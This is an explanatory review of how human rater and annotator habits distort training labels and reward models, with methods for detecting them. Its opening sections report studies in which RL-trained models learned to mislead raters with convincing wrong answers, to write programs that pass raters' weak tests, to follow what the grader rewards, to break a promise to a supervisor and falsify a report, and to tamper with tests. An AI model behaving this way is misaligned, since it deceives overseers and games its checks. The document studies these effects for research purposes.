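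The raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Their comments and the answers suggest that before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when defending a wrong answer, and that afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but the rater's tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

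Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is the clearest example of a rater habit shaping a policy. People checked programs with a few easy tests, the reward reflected that habit, and the policy learned to write programs that satisfied new people who checked the same way. This doesn't show that the model predicted what its raters would do, because a model that had only learned to handle simple inputs, with no information about who would check its work, could produce the same results.

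Raters with more time might have caught more of the errors, and Wen and colleagues did not test how the results vary with rater skill. They studied only two tasks, using models that are small by current standards. A larger model might gain more real accuracy from the same training, or become even more convincing when it is wrong.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Researchers can test whether a model predicts its grader by changing the model's information about what the grader rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

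They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties want from a model's code. One set described an automated grader that rewards double quotation marks and users who prefer single ones. Another set reversed the two preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and compared

(rate of double quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate when the users want them)

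The difference will be positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The method has to set the grader against another party because a helpful model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four kinds of task.

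Across 14 kinds of programming task, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

The difference was much larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this:

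| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what the grader rewarded. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early version, so it was not simply more dishonest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

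Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where the models could earn the reward by tampering with the tests. When the choice was between two ways of building a list, this training raised one model's average difference in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned tampering, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to tamper with tests.

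Unlike the vault argument and the experiment with human raters, these results are direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its grader. They also suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen this dependence. But the evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, and safety training might have changed the outcome. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable, and training on fictional documents may have changed the models in other ways.

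The grader in the documents was also an automated system for scoring code. A model that has solved millions of programming problems has had many chances to learn what such a system rewards. Human raters differ and their reasons are harder to infer, so a chatbot trained on their preferences may benefit less from predicting them and more from adopting habits that please most of them.

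## Finding wrong labels one at a time

A developer can try to keep annotators' habits out of a model by finding the wrong labels before training. Reviewing every label by hand is slow, so developers often run an automatic checker first. These checkers usually train a model on the labels and then flag the labels that the model gives a low probability. A photograph of a truck labelled "car" gets a low probability if the model has learned from thousands of similar photographs labelled "truck".

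Using the loss to find wrong labels works poorly once the model has memorised them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image network on a version of CIFAR-10N that keeps a wrong label wherever any of the three crowd workers gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong. They measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.98 after two passes through the data but only 0.76 after 40 passes, when the network reproduced 99% of the wrong labels. Checkers therefore rely on predictions from early in training, or on held-out predictions, which come from a model that never trained on the example.

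### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, estimates which labels are wrong and how many are wrong in each class. Suppose a dataset has 600 photographs labelled "car" and 400 labelled "truck". The developer divides the photographs into four parts and trains four models, each on a different three of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it didn't see, so every photograph gets a held-out probability for each class.

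The next step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the photographs with that label. Suppose this is 0.85 for cars and 0.70 for trucks. A photograph counts as a confident truck if its probability for "truck" is at least 0.70, whatever its label. If it passes more than one threshold, it counts towards its most probable class. Separate thresholds allow for the model being less accurate on some classes than others. A photograph labelled "truck" with a probability of 0.80 for "car" doesn't count as a confident car, even though its probability for "truck" is at most 0.20.

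Counting the photographs gives a small matrix:

| Label in the dataset | Confident car | Confident truck | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" (600) | 450 | 50 | 100 |
| "Truck" (400) | 15 | 285 | 100 |

The method assumes that the uncounted photographs in each row divide in the same proportions as the counted ones. Multiplying the first row by 600/500 gives 540 cars and 60 trucks among the "car" labels. Multiplying the second by 400/300 gives 20 cars and 380 trucks among the "truck" labels. This gives an estimate of 80 wrong labels, or 8% of the dataset. A common rule then flags the 60 "car" labels for which the probability of "truck" exceeds that of "car" by the most, and the 20 "truck" labels for which the probability of "car" exceeds that of "truck" by the most.

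These numbers also give an estimated transition matrix. Annotators appear to have labelled 60 of 440 trucks "car" (14%) but only 20 of 560 cars "truck" (4%). Confident learning can represent errors that favour one class, but it assumes that every truck is equally likely to be mislabelled.

### Loss, margins and training history

A simpler checker ranks the labels by held-out loss, −log p(label), and a reviewer starts with the highest-loss labels. The ranking doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong.

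The area under the margin needs only one training run. On each pass through the data, the margin is the network's raw score for the given label, before conversion into a probability, minus the highest score of any other class. The area under the margin is the average of these margins over all passes. A truck mislabelled "car" might have margins of −4, −3, −1, 1 and 2. The network reproduces the wrong label by the end, but the average is still −1. A correctly labelled truck might have margins of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, with an average of 3.6.

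Training-dynamics maps, also known as dataset cartography, plot each example by the average probability the model assigns to its label over passes through the training data, and by how much that probability varies. Mislabelled examples tend to fall where both are low, because the model assigns their labels a low probability for most of training. Correctly labelled but very difficult examples can fall there too.

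*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such scores on images and tables, with artificial and real errors. No score was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the network's probabilities over all passes and computed the margin from that average. Most scores other than confident learning worked better with predictions from a single ordinary training run than with held-out predictions.

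### What happens when the error recurs

All these checkers depend on the wrong label being unusual for its kind of item. Suppose a share h of the items that look alike to the model have the same wrong label and the others have the right one. A well-trained model then gives the wrong label a probability of h on new items of that kind. The loss is −log h if the item has the wrong label and −log(1 − h) if it has the right one:

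| Share with the wrong label | Loss of a wrong label | Loss of a right label |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 56% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |

In the earlier example, annotators labelled 56% of head-on trucks "car", which is enough to make the correct labels on head-on trucks look slightly more suspicious than the wrong ones. If they had labelled 95% "car", nearly every high-loss label on these trucks would be correct. A developer who automatically replaced suspicious labels would then remove the correct labels, which are the last evidence against the habit.

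Using the training history doesn't help find wrong labels that come from a consistent annotator habit, because a network learns a common habit early. Confident learning doesn't help either. If annotators habitually label trucks seen head-on as "car", the network would confidently predict "car" for them, and the method would accept the wrong labels.

### Putting real human errors back into clean data

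Researchers often test checkers by changing correct labels at random, which produces errors that are easy to find. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used mistakes that people had really made. Their main dataset, TweetNLP, contains about 26,000 words and symbols from tweets, and experts had labelled each one with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Crowd workers had later labelled the same data. Chong and colleagues treated the experts' labels as correct and replaced some of them with the workers' errors in three ways:

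- **Dissenting label.** They replaced randomly chosen expert labels with labels from workers who had disagreed.
- **Dissenting worker.** They picked a worker at random and copied all of that worker's disagreements with the experts, then repeated this with other workers until they reached the error rate they wanted.
- **Crowd majority.** They used the workers' most common label wherever it differed from the experts' label.

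The dissenting-worker method preserves the habits of individuals, and the crowd-majority method preserves labelling conventions.

They then trained DeBERTa, a language model, on versions with up to 20% wrong labels. They measured its accuracy against test labels with the same kind of errors, which are all a developer would normally have, and against the experts' labels. When the errors were uniform or depended only on the class, accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high. With the more challenging human errors, it fell steadily as the error rate rose, while accuracy on the flawed test labels appeared to improve.

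To test detection, Chong and colleagues averaged the held-out probabilities of three models and ranked the labels by loss. They compared a set of mixed errors, four fifths of them from dissenting workers and the rest dissenting labels, with the full set of crowd-majority errors:

| | Mixed errors | Crowd-majority errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 5% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy on flawed test labels | 89.3% | 89.3% |
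| Accuracy on experts' labels | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| Detection score | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged labels that are wrong, averaged over lists of different lengths. A random order would score about 0.05 on the mixed errors and 0.20 on the crowd-majority errors, so the checker's advantage over chance shrank even more than a comparison of the two scores would show. A reviewer who checked the most suspicious 10% of labels would find 88% of the mixed errors, but checking 41% of the labels would find only 65% of the crowd-majority errors.

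The two sets have different error rates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of error. Four times as many wrong labels would by itself give the checker worse data to learn from. Both columns also show the same measured accuracy, although one model's true accuracy is almost 11 points higher.

Chong and colleagues also corrected the most suspicious labels in the validation and test sets, choosing as many labels as there were errors. With mixed errors, measured accuracy rose to 92.9%, close to the true accuracy of 93.0%. With crowd-majority errors, it fell only to 88.5%, still 6.5 points above the true accuracy.

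Loss ranking did well at finding existing errors in a set of 25,000 film reviews. Crowd workers rechecked the 1,310 most suspicious labels and did not support the original label in 909 cases, compared with 541 for confident learning with a much simpler classifier. Many of the 909 reviews were probably ambiguous, because the workers agreed on a replacement label for only 328 of them. Adding confident learning to the language models made little difference in most tests, which suggests that the better model mattered more than the method used to find errors.

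### Where confident learning works

Li and colleagues tested confident learning on 5,000 images from each of several datasets, with an image network that had already trained on a large collection of photographs. Their published figures imply the share of wrong labels it found:

| Labels | Wrong | Estimated wrong | AUC | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 8.3% | 5.8% | 0.989 | 64% |
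| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 16.5% | 14.4% | 0.991 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10N, any worker's error | 39.4% | 34.3% | 0.967 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 20.5% | 0.998 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, errors in one direction | 20.1% | 17.4% | 0.919 | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, errors in one direction | 39.9% | 47.4% | 0.691 | 67% |

Confident learning separated correct labels from wrong ones almost perfectly on all three sets of human labels. The workers had habits, such as choosing "automobile" more readily than "truck", but the network could still identify most of their errors as unusual. It found the smallest share of the errors in the majority labels, where voting had removed many of the isolated mistakes.

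In the last two rows, the researchers changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class, such as from truck to automobile. At almost the same error rate, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.919 for these errors and 0.998 for random ones. On CIFAR-100, the AUC for these errors was 0.691, and 44% of the flagged labels were correct. The AUC for random errors on CIFAR-100 was 0.967 even when 60% of the labels were wrong.

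These artificial errors were still easier to find than a real habit might be. The researchers chose the images at random within each class, so no visible feature distinguished the mislabelled images from the others in their class, and the right label remained the most common for each class.

Li and colleagues also propose a checker that needs only the finished model. For each example, it computes how training on the label would change the model's parameters, ignores the overall size of the change, and compares the pattern with the average for each class. It flags the label if a different one would fit better. On the errors in one direction, its AUC was 0.992 for CIFAR-10 and 0.935 for CIFAR-100, well above confident learning. But the class averages come from the same labels, so a group of items with the same wrong label would affect the average they are compared with. On the human labels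 of CIFAR-100N, the checker found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar ones, such as two kinds of tree.

### The review of RVL-CDIP

Confident learning failed most clearly on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each page belongs to one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice, which the original release did not define. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote criteria for the categories and organised a review of every label. Seven undergraduates spent about two years on it, and the project leader rechecked every label they rejected or doubted and a sample of those they approved.

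The review found errors in 10.5% of the labels. About 5.2% of pages fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted several. Reviewers remained unsure about another 1%. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Pages wrongly placed in one category tended to belong in the same other category. Of the 3,878 relabelled "letters", 84% became memos, and 87% of the relabelled invoices became budgets.

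Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, of which the review had found 11.8% wrong or unsure. They used held-out predictions from eleven models, including these four:

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Estimated wrong | Wrong or unsure labels found | Flags that the review supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (images) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 47.6% |
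| DiT (images) | 92.8% | 3.6% | 15.8% | 47.1% |
| LayoutLMv3 (images, text and layout) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 57.1% |

Across the eleven models, the estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%, and the method found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong or unsure labels. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model. Among letters, the category with the most errors, confident learning flagged 5.6% of the pages and found only 12% of the wrong labels.

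Ranking the labels by how suspicious they were, instead of using the standard cutoff, helped somewhat. The review had rejected or doubted 4,719 labels. If a reviewer checked that many labels, starting with the most suspicious, 34.5% to 40% of them would be wrong or uncertain.

Confident learning failed on RVL-CDIP because the models had learned the dataset's errors. The number of errors can't explain the failure, because the method found 82% of the wrong labels in a version of CIFAR-10N with a higher error rate. The published accuracies imply that LayoutLMv3 reproduced the original label on about 77% of the pages that the reviewers had rejected or doubted. On the pages with a new label, it predicted the old one 75.8% of the time and the new one 15.7% of the time. On this dataset, a model with higher accuracy on the original labels can be worse at finding wrong ones, because reproducing the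 errors raises its measured accuracy.

One recurring page, which contains only a notice that the image is not available online, shows how this happens. The words "image not available" appear on 494 pages, 375 of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for each of the 54 such pages in the test set. None of the 54 is an advertisement, but a checker based on these classifiers would accept the 43 labelled "advertisement" and flag the other 11.

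Duplicates might have contributed to the failure, since 35% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data. If the copy has the same wrong label, the model can reproduce that label without learning a general habit. But only 21% of the wrong or unsure pages that received no new category had a near-copy, and confident learning still found just 10% to 22% of the pages in this group. The identification codes that lawyers had stamped on the pages also had an influence, because they show where a page came from in the archive. Erasing these codes reduced agreement with the original labels mainly on pages whose content didn't support the label.

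### Whether the reviewers found errors or differences of convention

The reviewers judged the labels by criteria that Larson and Leach had written, so some of the "errors" may be differences of convention. Cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budgets they had sampled and 3.8% of the invoices. Choosing "invoice" would have been equally defensible. They also say that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and accept that another team would draw some boundaries differently. Changes from letter to memo, or between invoice and budget in either direction, make up 43% of all the new labels.

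In a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the reviewers' agreement had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good, but people applying the same written criteria should agree fairly often even if the criteria are arbitrary.

Better evidence comes from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and had never trained on these labels. It received each page image and the 16 category names. It agreed with the original label on 79% of the pages that the reviewers had approved. The published accuracies imply that it agreed on only about a fifth of the pages they had rejected or doubted, and that it chose the reviewers' new label on roughly 60% of the relabelled pages. Jev was not given the written criteria, so many of the corrections must match the ordinary meaning of the category names.

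The objection is also weak for pages that fit no category, such as the notices about missing images. More than half of the wrong or unsure test labels are on such pages. Confident learning did no better on the test pages that weren't given a new category, most of which fit none, than on the relabelled pages, where disputes about category boundaries matter most. The 11.8% figure therefore depends on the criteria, but confident learning's failure to detect most of the errors probably doesn't. Larson and Leach treat their general conclusion about confident learning as a hypothesis because it comes from a single dataset.

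The labels on the disputed pages, like the "car" labels on the pickups, may follow a consistent convention. The developer has to decide whether that convention suits the model's purpose.

### Preference pairs and instruction data

The same idea applies to preference pairs. A developer can train a reward model on most of the pairs and compute its loss on each of the rest. A very high loss may mean the rater pressed the wrong button or mixed up the two answers. None of the four studies above tested checkers on preference pairs, but earlier findings about raters and reward models suggest how checkers would behave.

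An unlikely choice is often a genuine preference. If 70% of raters would prefer one answer, 30% of the labels will go to the other even if nobody makes a mistake. The statistical model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to hh-rlhf mispredicted about 29% of new choices, and a checker based on it would flag all of them as possible errors.

A checker could also strengthen a bias towards long answers. When the reward model that Singhal and colleagues tracked was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher, so the most suspicious labels would tend to be those where the annotator chose the shorter one.

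Suppose the longer answer wins 5,570 of 10,000 pairs, the same rate as in WebGPT, and a developer deletes the 1,000 most suspicious pairs. If the shorter answer won all of the deleted pairs, the longer one now wins 5,570 of the remaining 9,000, or 61.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead grows from 0.23 to 0.48 points, so cleaning the data would roughly double the preference for length.

Confident learning's count matrix would not reveal this bias either. The two classes in a preference dataset are "first answer" and "second answer", and developers usually show the answers in random order. The longer answer therefore comes first about half the time, so a habit of choosing it produces roughly equal numbers of errors in both directions.

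Labels from another model may look especially clean. A reward model labelled most of the comparisons in the Skywork collection, and it applied the same preferences to each one. A new reward model should predict those labels easily, including the ones that people would reject.

Instruction data consists of prompts with example answers for supervised training. It has no fixed list of classes, so confident learning doesn't apply directly. A developer can instead rank the answers by their average loss per word. This should find garbled text and answers attached to the wrong prompt, but it will also flag good answers that contain rare names or are written in an unusual style.

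The timing matters for text as much as for images. Li and colleagues tested nine combinations of a language model and a text-classification dataset, with about 40% of the labels wrong. Once training had finished, ranking by loss had an average AUC of 0.56, little better than guessing, and their own method reached 0.72. A developer who uses a language model that has finished training to check its own training examples may therefore miss most of the errors.

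Loss is also lower for answers that follow a habit their writers share. Suppose 90% of the answers in a dataset end with an offer of further help. A model trained on them gives such an ending a probability of about 0.9, so including the offer adds about 0.1 to the loss, while leaving it out adds 2.3. Other things being equal, the checker would rank the answers without the offer as more suspicious.

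## Finding the pattern behind the labels

Checking labels one at a time misses an annotator's habit because each wrong label resembles many others. Across the whole dataset, a habit makes labels predictable from features that shouldn't determine them. Several methods search for such features, but some require the developer to specify a suspected feature in advance, and none can show on its own whether a pattern is a mistake.

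### Training on part of the input

Training a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone was a partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the general method in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*: choose a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the label, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a model from scratch, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test set. The test needs only the existing labels and an input with separable parts. It can find clues that are visible only across many items, which people miss when they read items one by one.

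A low score doesn't prove that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in a copy of SNLI. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F. They chose the other combinations so that each code word appeared equally often with every label. The code words therefore don't help a model that reads only one sentence, but a model that reads both can use them to label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

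The real SNLI contains weaker clues of this kind. A BERT model given only the hypothesis labelled 70.1% of pairs correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which cut the model's errors by about 15%. In one pair, the premise is that a boy is smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The training data included similar contradictions in which a child smiled at a camera, although the word "camera" itself doesn't contradict crying.

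As Srikanth and Rudinger objected, a high score doesn't show that a model trained on the whole input uses the clue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested both the data and the models. In one of their benchmarks, an automated procedure makes an AI agent go wrong at a chosen step, and a judge model has to find that step in the record of the run. The procedure acts as the annotator here, and it leaves its own patterns in the data. A simple classifier that scored the reasoning at each step without seeing the other steps found the error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1 read whole runs of the first agent and found the error in only 59% of them.

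The first agent's written reasoning also stopped after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and tested the judges again. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored almost 100%, lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while judges without that training lost at most 9. All the judges could see where the reasoning stopped, but only the trained ones depended heavily on that clue.

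### Testing one feature at a time

A partial-input test shows that clues exist without naming them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test individual features, usually single words. For each word they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ · (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. With balanced labels, p₀ is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three.

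Suppose a word appears in 1,000 items of a balanced two-label task, and 55% of them have the label "positive". Then z = 0.05 / 0.0158 = 3.2. Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 1,300 tests. That is convincing evidence if only one word is tested, but testing every word in a vocabulary the size of SNLI's, about 28,000 different words, could produce about 20 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each word, with a threshold of about z = 5. At 55%, the word would have to appear in about 2,500 items to reach that threshold.

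Many words in SNLI passed, including some that look harmless. "For" and "to" had the strongest statistical link with the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest with entailment. To see whether a trained model had picked up such links, the researchers gave it single words as input. It assigned the linked label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so this doesn't show how much the words matter in a full sentence.

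z also measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the habit. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "nobody", all in contradictions, which gives a z of about 10. A common word that appears 100,000 times, with 36% of its uses under one label, would have a z of about 18 despite the much weaker habit. A developer should therefore look at p̂ as well.

Gardner and colleagues explain how a mild habit produces these links. Suppose an annotator thinks of examples at random but, with probability r, discards any that combines "amazing" with a negative label and thinks of another. The share of "amazing" items with a positive label becomes 1 / (2 − r), so discarding only 18% of these examples raises the share to 55%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the habit easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of n, but the share stays at 55%.

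The test misses clues made up of several features. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example with four training items: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so every z is zero. A model could still memorise the four word pairs, and would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". A developer can test pairs of words too, but the number of candidates grows quickly, and each one raises the threshold for all the others.

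### Whether every such correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should predict the label, so every such correlation is spurious. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) argues against treating all these correlations alike. It distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature would change the correct label. The most troubling features predict the label even though changing them would leave the correct label the same. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the correct label often depends on a feature that can't determine it alone. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning,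 but many sentences with "not" are not contradictions.

Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a different objection, that some correlations are useful default knowledge, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. They add that removing every correlation, including those between word combinations and labels, would leave nothing to learn.

Much of this dispute is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants to classify film reviews accurately should use "amazing". Someone looking for annotator habits cares more about the origin of the correlation, which z doesn't measure. "Amazing" would predict praise in reviews that people wrote for their own reasons, whereas "sleeping" probably predicts contradiction only because crowd workers needed a quick way to contradict a caption. A developer can investigate the origin by checking whether the correlation persists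 in text collected in a different way.

### Changing the feature and scoring again

For preference data, a developer can avoid relying on correlations by rewriting answers to change one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for cancelling out the side effects of rewriting.

One experiment demonstrated the problem by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it presumably doesn't. A review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the whole difference probably comes from the typing errors.

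RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", and the score stayed at −5.6. For an answer that has the feature, the estimated effect is

score(rewritten twice, feature restored) − score(rewritten once, feature removed)

Both versions have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out and the estimated effect is zero. For an answer without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. RATE averages the differences over many answers. In the experiment, as the researchers added more typing errors, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews moved further from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

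The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions of rewriting and their influence on the score simply adds to that of the feature. Correcting spelling probably meets the first condition, but other side effects won't. Suppose GPT-4o adds 40 words when it makes an answer more flattering and cuts 40 when it makes one less flattering. If a reward model gives 0.3 points for 40 extra words and nothing for flattery, RATE will report an effect of 0.3 for flattery. More rewriting can't correct this. The developer has to notice the difference in length, then change the rewriting instructions or compare answers of equal length.

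Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that reports of length bias might mainly reflect faulty measurement. Later evidence doesn't support dismissing the bias altogether. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites, and their reward models still favoured length more than people did. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, as well as biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular language models.

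A rewriting test works only if researchers can name the feature and a language model can change it without changing the rest of the text. RATE also measures only which features raise the reward model's score, not which features raters prefer.

### Searching without a suspect

The methods above would miss a habit that nobody thought to test for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searches preference pairs for features without starting from a list of them.

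The researchers first convert each answer in a pair into an embedding and subtract one embedding from the other. From these differences, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active features, learns 32 features that capture how the answers in a dataset tend to differ. About four are active for a typical pair. Next, a language model generates a description of each feature from five pairs in which the feature is especially strong. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its actual values. Finally, they use a regression to estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

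The search covered seven datasets and found very different habits:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM, on contested topics | Declines to give an opinion | −14 |
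| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The examples suggest that the Community Alignment annotators disliked answers that brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. They probably weren't hostile to the subject itself, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Their choices may have been sensible, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

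The method can also separate shared habits from individual ones when the data identify the annotators. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% had the opposite preference.

Movva and colleagues found that the features alone could predict annotators' choices with about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. In 5,000 pairs where annotators had explained their choice, a language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed understandable and 41 of them helpful.

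These checks show that the features describe the choices, but not that the features caused them. To test whether one habit affects a reward model, the researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the data with the reversed labels chose it in 46.2%. This is good evidence that the original model had learned the habit from those pairs.

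The search can find only features that differ between the two answers. If both answers in every pair are formal, the data can't show whether raters prefer informal ones. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The method would therefore be poorly suited to finding raters who accept convincing mistakes. Adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't improve predictions, perhaps because the answers reveal most of what the user asked. But a feature based on the answers alone may not distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement with a user.

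*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes a simpler approach. It extracts written principles from preference data and checks whether a language model that follows them can reproduce the original choices. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

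Plausible descriptions still need testing. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. It then added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed, and even models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%.

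Each test uses a single rewrite, but requiring both results partly protects against side effects. If the rewriter always corrects the spelling, for example, both scores will tend to rise, and a false explanation will fail the second half of the test. A true explanation may fail for the same reason, so the pass rates probably understate how many explanations were right.

### Auditing the raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain from stressful working conditions come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance, and they set out how to test this. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall shift is f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 percentage points. Starting from even odds, this adds about 0.12 to the reward for such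 an answer.

Auditors would need the time and topic of each label and, ideally, a code for each rater. They would check whether raters' preferences change during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether the change remains after accounting for differences in topic, instructions and the models being rated. Agreement between raters wouldn't rule out the problem, because the preferences of people with the same employer, schedule and material may change in the same way.

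Shared conditions also make a shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200, each gives one judgement, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Detecting a shift of 3 percentage points from 50% with z = 3 takes 2,500 independent judgements, or about 52,000 from groups like these.

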